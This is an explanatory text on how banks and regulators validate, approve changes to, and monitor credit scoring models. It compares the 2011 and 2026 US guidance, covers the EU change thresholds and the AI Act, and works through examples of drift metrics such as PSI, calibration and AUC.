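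The analyst who built the new model worked with the traders and had never designed one of this type. He had expected it to produce higher risk figures than the old model. When it produced lower ones, he couldn't say exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model. The unit's risk managers were poorly placed to stop him. JPMorgan's own inquiry concluded that there were too few of them, that some lacked the necessary skills, and that some did not feel independent of the business or able to ask hard questions.

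The bank's model reviewers missed the problem too. According to Dolfing (2024), who draws on the bank's internal report, they relied on limited testing against past results and did not compare the new model with the old one. JPMorgan told the Senate investigators that it normally ran old and new models side by side for several months. SR 11-7, then nine months old, recommended the same comparison. The case shows that a validation policy offers little protection when the people who want a model approved can hurry its reviewers, but a single case that became famous because it went wrong cannot show how often this happens.

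### What changed in April 2026

The table compares the two texts.

| Subject | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates, including methods that rely on expert judgment | A "complex" quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories; excludes simple arithmetic, and fixed rules with no such theory behind them |
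| Size of bank | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Chiefly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Validation before first use | Expected, in proportion to risk; temporary exceptions allowed | General practice; an urgent business need can justify earlier use with added controls |
| Independence | Validators should generally not build or use the model, or have a stake in the result | Enough independence to stay objective; rigor matters more than organizational structure |
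| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Legal force | Not binding, but examiners expected banks to follow it | Not binding, and failure to follow it brings no supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The 2026 definition could exclude some simple credit scoring methods. The 2011 definition covered judgment-based "expert scorecards" because their output is a number, but a bank could now argue that such a scorecard is a set of fixed rules with no statistical theory behind it. The law firm Orrick expects banks to reconsider such tools (*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Yet the Nairobi startup whose first borrowers mostly failed to repay was using this kind of model.

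The regulators also narrowed the definition of model risk. In 2011 it covered any adverse consequence of a wrong or misused model, and now it covers only adverse financial consequences. When a bank refuses creditworthy people because its model is wrong, those people bear most of the harm, and the profit the bank loses never appears in its accounts.

The 2011 text set no minimum size, but Orrick describes that guidance as most relevant to banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The new threshold is 30 times that figure. Smaller banks can still fall within the new guidance if they depend heavily on complex models.

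The two texts are closer than they look on independence and first use. The 2011 guidance already said that independence was not an end in itself and that results mattered more than reporting lines. It also let banks use a model before full validation if they set a deadline for finishing the work or limited the model's use. But it backed the general principle of independence with specific measures that the newer text omits, such as tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews and giving them explicit authority to challenge developers. "Urgent business need" is also a risky reason for an exception, since the people who most want a model approved are often the ones who can claim that it is urgent.

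The biggest change is that, under the new text, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was never formally binding, as the Federal Reserve told the GAO in 2019. The GAO nevertheless found that it was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so the Federal Reserve should have sent it to Congress before it took effect, but it had not done so. In practice, SR 11-7's force came from examiners, who could criticize a bank for falling short of it.

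In a footnote, the regulators keep their power to act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's notice *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) likewise rules out criticism only for non-compliance "alone". An examiner who finds that a bank skipped validation must therefore show that the omission was unsafe or broke a law. That may be difficult with a new scoring model, because it will take about a year to see from the first loans it approves whether it works.

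Examiners have also lost some of their more detailed instructions. In its 2026 bulletin *Model Risk Management*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the model risk booklet from its examiners' handbook. It also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on safety and consumer compliance.

Ordinary machine learning models remain covered, including those that score loan applicants, but an AI agent that collected an applicant's documents and decided on the loan would not be. The regulators wrote that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for such tools, and they announced plans to request information about how banks use AI.

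Banks had complained that the old system was expensive and rigid. According to Orrick, banks spent heavily on validation cycles, documentation and separate departments because of it, and examiners applied it more strictly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC partly accepted this complaint in 2025, when it told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate every model annually. Opponents also objected that banks had to validate tools that had little effect on their finances. These complaints don't show how much money the rules wasted, but the one about small banks is plausible, because a full validation costs about the same whether a model is used for a thousand loans or a million.

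An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), agrees that the old rules suited large language models badly, but objects that regulators removed them in the new text without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still want to know how a bank tests and challenges its AI agents. If so, banks will have to answer without an agreed standard. A standard still exists for scoring models, but the risk there is that a bank that wants to save money now has less reason to meet it.

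### Whether validation catches faulty models

The best evidence comes from Europe, where banks need permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Starting in 2016, the European Central Bank organized 200 on-site investigations of these models at 65 banks. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 faults, about 29 per investigation, and rates about 30 percent of them as severe. For loans to consumers and small businesses, 67 percent of investigations found at least one severe fault in how the bank estimated the probability of default. Many of the faults concerned scoring functions that poorly separated risky borrowers from safe ones.

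Banks were already using these models, and EU rules required them to have an internal validation function. The investigators therefore found many problems that the banks' own validators had missed or failed to get fixed. A related review of 55 banks points to some reasons. Validators often lacked proper tests of how well a model ranked borrowers or how its forecasts compared with outcomes, or had no adequate threshold for deciding that a model had failed. At some banks, the organizational structure did not ensure that validators were independent.

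The investigations led the ECB to restrict the use of models in about three-quarters of its 253 decisions. It estimated that these restrictions, together with model changes it approved, would increase the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets.

These figures probably overstate how often underwriting models are faulty. The ECB acknowledges that some findings arose because national authorities had read the rules differently or the rules were unclear. Incentives also differ, because a bank can hold less capital if its capital model underestimates risk, while the same error in an underwriting model leads it to make bad loans. Even so, outside investigators with full access found many faults in models that had already passed the banks' internal controls.

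More than 40 percent of the corrections that the ECB ordered had deadlines of 12 to 18 months, and only a quarter were due sooner. A lender that retrained its model every month would go through at least a dozen versions before such a deadline. The ECB dealt with the delay by restricting a model or requiring more cautious calculations as soon as it found that a bank was holding too little capital. Supervisors of a faster-changing system would depend even more on such temporary limits.

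Examiners can also find a problem and do too little about it, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021 despite repeatedly observing weak risk management. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors had identified various weaknesses but did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, the ABA Banking Journal reported. The inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concluded that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's changing risks. The bank failed because of rising interest rates and uninsured deposits, so the case is not evidence about scoring models, but it does show that access to internal documents is not enough if examiners are slow to use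 their authority.

None of this is causal evidence that validation or examination improves credit scoring. Such evidence would require comparing similar models with and without independent review. The public record also makes validation look less effective than it is, by an unknown amount. Investigators may write a long report when a validated model fails badly, but the evidence stays in the bank's confidential files when a validator stops a bad model before launch.

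The 2026 guidance may make a better test possible, because researchers could compare banks just below the $30 billion threshold with banks just above it. If the smaller banks cut back on validation and their default predictions then became less accurate than those of the larger banks, that would suggest validation had been helping. The comparison would take several years, and researchers would learn little from it if the smaller banks kept their old practices, or if the larger ones also cut back because examiners no longer criticize them for it.

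### Vendor models and nonbank lenders

Many smaller banks buy scoring models from outside companies, which may refuse to reveal the code, the training data or the method. The bank is still responsible for complying with the law. FinRegLab found that some vendors routinely provide detailed reports on how they built and tested a model, while others share much less to protect trade secrets. Before signing a contract, a bank can ask where the data came from, whether the training sample resembled its own customers, and how the vendor will report the results of later checks.

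A bank can test a model without seeing its formula. Suppose the formula that gave the applicant 578 points belonged to a vendor that kept it secret. The bank could resubmit her file, changing only the share of her available credit in use from 85 to 45 percent. Her score would rise to 613, which would show how strongly the model responds to that input. The bank could also compare the vendor's scores with how its own borrowers repaid and with another model's scores. The 2011 guidance recommended relying more on such methods when a vendor withheld its code.

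Outside testing would not reveal that the vendor had trained the model on an unusual group of borrowers, or that the model behaves oddly for a type of applicant the bank never thought to try. The results also go out of date when the vendor changes the model. A bank could detect unannounced changes by submitting the same test files every week and checking whether the scores differ, though it would notice only changes that affected those files.

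The 2026 guidance keeps the principle that banks should validate vendor models. But the banks least able to do so are often small, and most of them fall below the $30 billion threshold. If hundreds of small banks bought the same faulty model, each might see too few defaults to detect the fault. Examiners who visit many banks would be better able to notice it, if they still asked about models at banks of that size.

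Nonbank lenders are outside this system, so no bank examiner reads their files, even if they use the same scoring model as a large bank. Bank supervisors can review such a model indirectly if a bank uses it for the bank's own loans, because it then counts as a vendor model. Otherwise, most of the outside pressure to validate the model comes from investors, who can demand evidence that it predicts losses but have little reason to ask about creditworthy applicants the lender turned down.

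## Deciding which model updates need fresh approval

Validators approve a specific version of a model, but each refit creates a new one. If a bank refitted a scoring model monthly and each validation took three months, three validations would always be under way and every version would be out of date before its launch. If the bank validated only the original, it would soon be lending with a model that no independent person had examined. Banks deal with this through change control. They freeze the approved version, set rules in advance for which changes are minor and which are material, log the minor ones, and send the material ones back for validation or approval.

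### How change control works

The bank first records exactly what the validators approved. For the hypothetical scoring model described earlier, the record would include the inputs, their weights, the scale that converts odds into points, and the code that turns a credit file into inputs. It would also include the surrounding open-source software, because FinRegLab reports that upgrading it can shift a model's outputs even when nobody has changed the model. Some banks therefore package a model with the exact software it was built on. This can conflict with the work of their security staff, who want to install patches quickly.

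Suppose the lender's rule is that a refit counts as a minor change if it keeps the same inputs and formula, ranks recent borrowers at least as well as the approved version, and changes the decision for no more than 2 percent of recent applicants. Staff run both versions on the same 10,000 applications. If 150 decisions differ and the refit meets the other conditions, they release it, log the data and test results, and keep the old version so they can restore it. If 400 differ, they send the refit to the validators.

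The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold's value. Suppose the old and new versions each approve 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants, but the new one rejects 500 people the old one approved and approves 500 the old one rejected. The approval rate is still 60%, so a threshold based on that rate would allow the refit without fresh approval, even though 1,000 people would receive a different decision.

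A lender can also classify changes by kind, for example by treating any new input as material and any refit as minor. The refit described earlier, which gave less weight to heavy use of available credit, would then count as minor, even though it moved the woman who had scored 578 out of automatic rejection. Classifying changes by how much they change scores would treat that refit as material, but it could miss a new data source that barely affects scores today and becomes unreliable next year.

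US banks decide for themselves which model updates need fresh approval. According to FinRegLab, the refits that many banks exempt from full validation still undergo some testing. Banks usually also define in advance the "significant" changes that trigger more validation or another compliance review, such as using an existing model for a new purpose or making meaningful changes to its inputs. They generally consider a change significant if it substantially affects the model's outputs, but they define the triggers differently, and FinRegLab gives no typical figures. The same refit could therefore go to validators at one bank but not at another.

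The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance lists the "frequency and scope of model changes" among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates, but it sets no threshold for a material change. Because the guidance also carries no penalty for non-compliance, a bank that defined "minor" changes very broadly would be hard to fault.

### Numerical thresholds in Europe

The European Union does set numerical thresholds, but for changes to the models that banks use to calculate their required capital. These rules still affect lending, because EU law requires the models' default estimates to play an essential role in credit approval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) divides changes into three categories, partly by how much they reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital.

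In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, proposed amending the 2014 regulation. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) keeps the thresholds for changes to existing models but shortens the list of changes that need approval whatever their size. The draft has no legal force until the Commission adopts it, and the EU's legal database lists the 2014 regulation, as amended in 2015, as in force.

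| Category | Fall in risk-weighted assets | Examples from the 2026 draft | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1.5% or more for the whole banking group, or 15% or more for the loans the model covers | Replacing a simple regression with a neural network | Get permission first |
| Notify before use | 5% or more for the loans the model covers | Changing inputs or their weights; refits that go beyond adding the latest year of data | Notify the supervisor at least two months ahead |
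| Notify after use | Anything smaller | A refit that only adds the latest year of data | Notify the supervisor at least once a year |

A change's size and its kind can put it in different categories, and the stricter one applies. Suppose a banking group has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and one mortgage model accounts for €20 billion of them. An update that cuts the total by €0.9 billion removes 4.5 percent of the model's share and 0.9 percent of the group's total, so the bank can report it afterwards. A cut of €1.2 billion is 6 percent of the model's share and needs two months' notice. A cut of €1.6 billion needs permission because it exceeds 1.5 percent of the group's total.

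The thresholds apply only to reductions. An update that raised the mortgage model's figure by 30 percent would not trigger any of them. This makes sense for a supervisor who worries that banks hold too little capital, but it would be a poor rule for underwriting, where overestimating risk leads lenders to reject people who would have repaid.

The EBA considered using a purely numerical test to decide which model changes were material and so needed approval. It estimated that this would have removed about 70 percent of the material changes of the previous three years, and judged such a large reduction unwarranted. Most of those changes had therefore needed approval only because of their kind. The EBA argued that a fundamental change in how a model ranks borrowers may have little effect on capital now and a large one at another stage of the business cycle. The estimate doesn't show that the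 extra reviews found faults. It also covers years in which many banks were repairing their models, so later changes may be more routine.

The EBA also considered treating a change as material only if it met both tests, kind and size. It rejected the idea because an update that sharply reduced a bank's capital requirement could then avoid approval if it didn't match anything on the list.

Banks have disagreed with supervisors over whether refitting a model on new data counts as a change. The 2014 regulation exempts the "on-going alignment" of a model to the data used in its calculations, and some read this as covering refitting. The EBA's draft would rule out that reading by stating that refitting a model is a change even if only the data are new. Running an unchanged model on this month's borrowers would remain exempt.

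A refit would need approval if it altered the ranking of borrowers "in a fundamental manner", but each bank would still choose how to measure the change and what level counts as fundamental. The bank's independent reviewers would have to check how it had classified the change, which matters because the developers who propose an update have an interest in calling it minor. Under both the current rules and the draft, a bank that is in doubt must choose the stricter category.

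The rules also cover changes to the tests. Otherwise, a bank could get a weak update through by lowering the pass mark. Changes to a bank's validation framework currently need approval. Under the draft, a bank would instead have to give two months' notice before it removed a test of the model's performance, lowered a test's threshold or reorganized its validation unit. It could report stricter tests after introducing them, which banks had asked for because advance notice gave them a reason to put off improvements.

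### Rules for models that update themselves

During the EBA's consultation, some respondents asked for lighter treatment of routine recalibrations and warned that the existing text might deter banks from using machine learning. The EBA replied that credit risk is not supposed to change often, so a model's parameters should generally be stable. Banks that update machine learning models frequently should analyze why they need to, and every update must follow the rules on model changes.

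This would make frequent updating difficult. A monthly refit appears to go beyond the annual addition of new data, so a bank would have to give two months' notice of each one. By the time the January version went live in March, the bank would already have built two newer versions. A bank using an online learning system could not give two months' notice of changes the system had not yet computed.

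In 2021, five US federal regulators published a request for information on financial firms' use of AI. They asked how firms managed "dynamic updating", meaning AI that updates itself, sometimes without human involvement. They also asked how a firm could tell whether a system was working as intended if its outputs for the same inputs changed over time. Lenders can avoid the problem by retraining models offline, which the Bank Policy Institute described as typical in the letter mentioned earlier. The 2026 guidance has no separate rules for self-updating models.

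Britain and Canada rely on principles. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 (2023) has applied since May 2024 to UK banks with permission to use their own capital models. These banks must rate each model by importance and complexity and match the depth of validation to the rating. Canada's Guideline E-23, which the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published in 2025, takes effect in May 2027 and explicitly covers AI. It counts a model's autonomy among the factors that determine its risk rating. A bank could use either text to justify closer checks on a model that refits itself, but neither sets a numerical limit on how much such a model may change before someone must approve it again.

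The EU AI Act (2024) deals with continued learning more directly. Its high-risk category includes credit scoring but not fraud detection. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

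For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. A lender could therefore specify at the outset that its model will adjust the weights on ten named inputs within stated limits, and let it do so without a new assessment. The Act also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. The lender that closed a segment after 20 unlucky loans created such a loop. It is less clear whether this duty covers a model that staff refit offline, because such a model arguably stops learning when the bank releases it and is later replaced by the refitted version.

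The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody outside the company has to agree to the plan. Providers of credit scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they can write broad limits and then conclude that their own updates fall within them. A regulator could object only after the system had been making decisions.

These provisions do not apply to credit scoring yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for high-risk uses such as access to essential services, which includes credit scoring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the high-risk rules only once their design changes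 significantly. This gives lenders a reason not to redesign an old model, even if a redesign would make it more accurate.

The US Food and Drug Administration handles medical devices in a similar way, but it reviews the limits and tests for updates before the first one is released, a review the AI Act does not require for credit scoring. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that lists the planned modifications, explains how each will be tested, and assesses their risks. If the agency authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application.

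### When small changes add up

A threshold that applies to each update separately can miss a large total change. Suppose any update that cuts some measure by 1.5 percent or more needs approval, and a bank makes 12 updates that each cut it by 1.4 percent. None needs approval, but together they leave

0.986¹² ≈ 0.844

of the original figure, a cut of about 15.6 percent.

Real refits seldom all move the measure in the same direction. If each of the 12 moved it up or down by 1.4 percent at random, the typical total change would be a little under 5 percent, still more than three times the threshold. But there is reason to expect some consistency, because a bank gains from every update that lowers its capital requirement, and a lender that learns only from approved applicants can repeat the same error in each refit.

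EU law forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. Under the EBA's draft, changes made to the same model at the same time count as one change, and so do changes "of the same nature". A bank could still assess the parts of a change separately if the change takes more than a year to introduce, separate assessment makes the work more efficient, and the bank notifies the supervisor of its plan.

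The ban on splitting changes covers a bank that designs a large change and then introduces it in parts. The EBA's example is a bank that applies a new method of estimating what it can recover from collateral to some types of collateral first and to others later. The ban applies less clearly to repeated refits. If a bank refits its model in March and again in June, it could not have planned the June result in March, because the data behind it did not yet exist. The phrase "of the same nature" might cover such refits, but the EBA's explanation concerns a single change of method.

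The numerical thresholds do not fill this gap, because they compare the model just before and just after each change. Four refits that each cut a model's risk-weighted assets by 4.9 percent would reduce them by 18.2 percent in total. That is well above the 15 percent that requires approval, but each refit is below even the 5 percent that requires advance notice. The supervisor would still learn of the refits at least once a year and could intervene. Under the draft, it would probably learn of most of them in advance, because refitting more than once a year seems to require notice whatever the size of the change.

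Lenders could address the problem more directly in three ways. They could compare each update with the last approved version instead of the previous version. They could add up the size of every change, in either direction, and start a review when the total reaches a set limit. Or they could let each approval expire after a fixed time.

The table shows how many reviews each rule would trigger per year in three hypothetical cases, assuming every review ends in approval and the comparison or budget then restarts from the new version.

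| Rule | 12 monthly cuts of 1.4% | Monthly updates that alternate between a 1.4% cut and its reversal | Hourly cuts of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each update on its own, 1.5% threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compared with last approved version, 1.5% threshold | 6 | 0 | 57 |
| Cumulative budget of 5% | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Approval expires after 12 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total change in a year without any review | 15.6% cut | None | 58% cut |

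A threshold for single updates is almost useless for online learning, as the hourly case shows. Each change is 1/150 of the threshold, yet the measure would lose more than half its value in a year. Comparing each version with the last approved one would detect the decline after about six days.

To make that comparison, the lender has to keep the approved version working and run it on current applicants, which becomes harder if a data supplier stops providing one of its inputs. The rule also does not detect changes that cancel out in the chosen measure. This is harmless in the alternating case if the model really returns to its earlier state. But if the average returns to its earlier value while the model has started approving different people, the lender needs a measure that counts changed decisions.

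Approval can also make gradual change look normal. If reviewers approve six versions in a year, each 2.8 percent below the last, the total cut is 15.6 percent. To see this, reviewers would have to compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one.

A budget catches movement in both directions, but harmless fluctuations use it up too. If a model's average score moved up or down by half a percent every month, the changes would add up to 6 percent in a year and trigger a review, even if the score ended near where it started. Reviewers who saw many such cases might stop taking the reviews seriously.

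Expiry is the simplest rule and the only one that doesn't depend on choosing the right measure, so it would bring a model back to reviewers even if the model had changed in a way nobody had thought to track. But in the first case, 11 updates and a cut of 14.4 percent could go through before the deadline. Expiry is therefore better as a backstop to one of the other rules than as a replacement. US banks had something similar in the annual reviews that the 2026 guidance dropped.

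None of these rules solves the problem of speed. A system that needed 57 reviews a year would have little more than six days for each. If a review took a month, the system would have to either stop learning while it waited, which would turn online learning into periodic updating, or keep learning without approval.

### The cost of waiting

Reviews also delay good updates. Banks told the EBA that approval of material changes sometimes took several years. Banks have an interest in faster approval, but the EBA accepted that the number of applications had strained supervisors and caused "undue delays", including delays in fixing known faults.

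The applications also took up time that supervisors could have spent looking for problems themselves. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of banks' models in 2025. More than 90 percent followed a bank's request to use a new model or make a material change, so at most seven began some other way (ECB, 2026).

Whether a review is worth the delay depends largely on how often updates are faulty. Suppose a lender makes 20,000 loans a year and loses $4,000 on each default. A good refit would prevent 40 defaults a year, saving $160,000, so delaying it three months for review would cost $40,000. A faulty refit would raise the default rate by one percentage point for six months before anyone noticed, causing 100 extra defaults and a loss of $400,000.

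Even if the review caught every fault and the validators worked for free, the review would pay for itself only if at least one refit in 11 was faulty. If it took one month, one in 31 would be enough. The calculation leaves out applicants whom either version wrongly refuses, and a lender that counted their losses could reach a different answer. Still, the calculation suggests that shortening reviews can be better than abolishing them. One way to shorten them is to agree on the tests before the developers build the refit.

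Since October 1, 2026, the ECB has tried to reduce the delay by letting a bank start using a materially changed model soon after it submits a complete application, if the bank's own control staff credibly confirm that the model meets the rules. The ECB may inspect the model later, and it can still insist on inspecting sensitive cases first. Until the ECB has inspected a model, the bank cannot let its risk weights fall below 98 percent of their previous level.

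Suppose the bank with €20 billion of risk-weighted mortgage assets adopts a model that would reduce them to €17 billion. The bank can use the new model right away, but must count at least €19.6 billion until the ECB has checked it. If the model is wrong, the bank will have understated its requirement by far less than without this floor. The bank also has a reason to welcome an inspection, because it can't get the rest of the reduction without one.

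The arrangement depends on the banks' internal validators, and the ECB's earlier investigations found serious weaknesses in their work. The ECB argues that those investigations and a later repair program have substantially improved the models and the staff who review them. If it is wrong, faulty models will go into use sooner than before.

The floor also protects only the bank's capital. If the new model ranks borrowers badly, the bank can start refusing the wrong people on the first day. To get similar protection in underwriting, a lender could let a new version decide only a tenth of applications, or only small loans, until validators finish their work.

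## Monitoring a model after deployment

After approving an update, a lender still has to find out whether it works on new applicants. Some evidence is available the same day, but the most important evidence, whether borrowers repay, takes months to arrive.

| What the lender measures | When it is available | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and scores | Same day | Different people are applying, or a data feed has failed |
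| Approvals and overrides | Same day | Decisions have shifted, or staff trust the model less |
| Reason codes, the standard phrases that tell refused applicants what lowered their scores | Same day | One input is causing more refusals than before |
| First missed payments | One to two months | New borrowers are in trouble, or fraud has increased |
| Defaults | A year after the loan | The predictions were too high or too low |

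This delay is a particular problem for a model that changes often. If a lender releases a new version every month, it will have released 12 newer versions by the time it has a full year of outcomes for the loans that the January version approved.

Frequent updates also leave fewer loans for judging each version. A lender that makes 20,000 loans a year makes about 1,667 under each monthly version. If a version predicts that 8 percent will default, chance alone could produce from 112 to 155 defaults. A true default rate of 9 percent would produce about 150, so the lender usually couldn't tell that the version was wrong. A version that lasted one day would have about 55 loans and four or five defaults.

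A lender can partly solve this problem by pooling the predictions that each version made for its own loans. Over the whole year it would expect 1,600 defaults, give or take 75, but if the true default rate were 9 percent, it would see about 1,800. The lender could then tell that the updating routine was producing versions that underestimated risk, but not which versions did so. The lender can also keep old versions and use them to score later borrowers, so that one year's loans test many versions at once.

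Same-day measures can detect only some kinds of drift. Suppose a model predicts that 5 of 100 customers will default, and 10 do. Either people with the same characteristics have become riskier, or the lender now attracts customers who were rare in its training data. The lender can check applications for a change in its customers as they arrive, but it must wait for missed payments to confirm that people with the same characteristics have become riskier.

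### The population stability index

Lenders usually look for a change in applicants with the population stability index, or PSI. They divide applicants into bands, for example by score, and compare each band's expected share *e*, usually from the training data, with its actual share *a* today:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Suppose a lender forms three bands from its cut-offs for automatic rejection (600) and approval (700). When it built the model, the bands held 20, 60 and 20 percent of applicants. This month they hold 30, 55 and 15 percent. The calculation is:

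- Below 600: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041
- 600 to 699: (0.55 − 0.60) × ln(0.55 / 0.60) = 0.004
- 700 and above: (0.15 − 0.20) × ln(0.15 / 0.20) = 0.014

The total is about 0.06. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 a significant change. The upper threshold varies, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, sets it at 0.2. The lender's applicants count as stable by any of these thresholds, even though automatic rejections have risen by half.

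The thresholds have little statistical basis. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out that their error rates depend on the number of bands, the sample size and the underlying distribution. Even if nothing had changed, a lender with 50 applicants in these three bands would get a PSI of 0.06 or more nearly a quarter of the time. With 1,000 applicants, that would almost never happen by chance. With ten equal bands and 100 applicants, the PSI would exceed 0.10 by chance more than a third of the time.

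A lender could replace the thresholds with a formal test of whether the shares have changed. But du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warn in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that such tests are hard to interpret in large samples. With 100,000 applicants, a shift from 20/60/20 to 20.4/59.6/20 would be statistically significant, but few lenders would care. They suggest also measuring how far the old and new distributions overlap. For a shift from 20/60/20 to 30/55/15, the overlap is 20 + 55 + 15 = 90 percent, which is easier to understand than a PSI of 0.06, though the lender must still decide how much change matters.

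Small bands can also distort the index, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025). If a band's share fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, it would add 0.057 to the index, almost as much as the whole shift in the example.

*CredWise* (2026) cautions that a high population stability index (PSI) does not by itself show that a model has deteriorated. The paper compared loan data from 2007–2016 with data from the next two years and found that the PSI for the share of available credit in use rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018.

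A change in what the data measure can shift scores even when customers' risk stays the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit file for marketing, which adds one enquiry to each file. If the hypothetical scoring model described earlier counted those checks as applications, every score would fall by about 9 points.

### Calibration and ranking

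Once defaults arrive, the lender can check whether the model predicted the right number of them, which is called calibration, and whether it ranked borrowers in the right order. A model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose it sorts 3,000 borrowers into three equal groups:

| Group | Predicted defaults | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Middle 1,000 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
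| Riskiest 1,000 | 160 | 320 | 20 |
| Total | 240 | 480 | 240 |

In outcome A, the model predicted half as many defaults as occurred but ranked the groups correctly by risk. In outcome B, it predicted the total exactly but ranked the groups in reverse order. A lender that checked only the total would keep using the model in outcome B, even though it rated the groups that defaulted most as the safest.

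Validators also use the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the share of defaulter–repayer pairs that a model ranks correctly. Another measure of ranking is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. As the lender works down the ranking from the riskiest borrowers, the statistic is the largest amount by which the share of all defaulters covered so far exceeds the share of all repayers. In outcome A the riskiest group contains 67 percent of defaulters and 27 percent of repayers, so the statistic is 40 percentage points, which is a respectable result even though the model missed half the defaults.

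All these measures leave out refused applicants, whose outcomes the lender never sees.

### Models with hundreds of inputs

Computing a separate PSI for every input works acceptably for a model with ten inputs. But with 500 inputs and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, a lender would get about 25 false alarms every time it checked. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false by setting a stricter standard when a lender runs many tests.

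FinRegLab notes that the inputs to a machine learning model can differ greatly in how much they contribute to its predictions, so staff may spend a lot of time investigating alarms about real changes that barely affect the model. Some banks therefore give more weight to the most predictive inputs when monitoring.

Checking each input separately can also miss an important change. Suppose 30 percent of applicants use most of their available credit and 20 percent have a recent late payment. At first 4 percent of applicants have both problems, but later 16 percent do. If the two overall percentages stay the same, the PSI for each input is zero. A lender whose model rates the combination as especially risky would still refuse many more people. Some banks have added checks on several inputs together, and a lender can also monitor the scores themselves, because they reflect such combinations.

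Some banks also review the mix of reason codes, since a change in it can signal a problem. If "too many recent applications" rose from 10 to 25 percent of the reasons a lender gave for refusals, staff would know to examine that input. They might find that applicants had become more desperate for credit or that a data supplier had started counting applications twice. An input shows up in the mix only if it affects refusals, so reviewing the mix produces fewer irrelevant alarms than checking every input separately.

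A shift in scores or reason codes is harder to interpret when both the applicants and the model may have changed. Suppose the average score falls from 660 in January to 630 in June. If the January version of the model would have given June's applicants an average of 650, then 10 points of the fall come from the change in applicants and 20 from the updates to the model.

### Mortgage models before and after the financial crisis

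The US mortgage crisis shows how a familiar input can lose its meaning. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studies subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. During those years, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized (sold on to investors) rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent.

A lender that plans to keep a loan has reason to find out things that are hard to document, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. Investors who buy loans can't verify this "soft" information, so they don't pay extra for it. Rajan and colleagues argue that as lenders sold more loans, they stopped collecting soft information and approved people they would once have turned away after a conversation. Borrowers with a given credit score therefore became riskier as a group, even though the score was calculated from the same kinds of information.

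Interest rates support this account. In 1997, credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained about 3 percent of the variation in rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50 percent, which suggests that lenders were using less other information. The evidence is indirect, because researchers cannot observe what lenders knew but left out of the file.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997–2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, it predicted a default rate of about 6 percent, but the actual rate was 13.9 percent. For 2006 loans, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low. The average borrower's credit score rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so a lender monitoring only that input would have thought its customers were getting safer. A broader check could have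 raised concern, because the share of loans with limited or no documentation of income rose from about 25 to 45 percent.

Refitting the model with loans up to 2005 in the training data reduced the error for 2006 loans, but only to 15.1 points. The error fell to 6.1 points when the researchers also gave the model the later change in house prices, which no lender could have known. Falling prices therefore explain much of the failure, but not all of it. As a check, the researchers used the same method to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization had spread so far, and the average error was close to zero.

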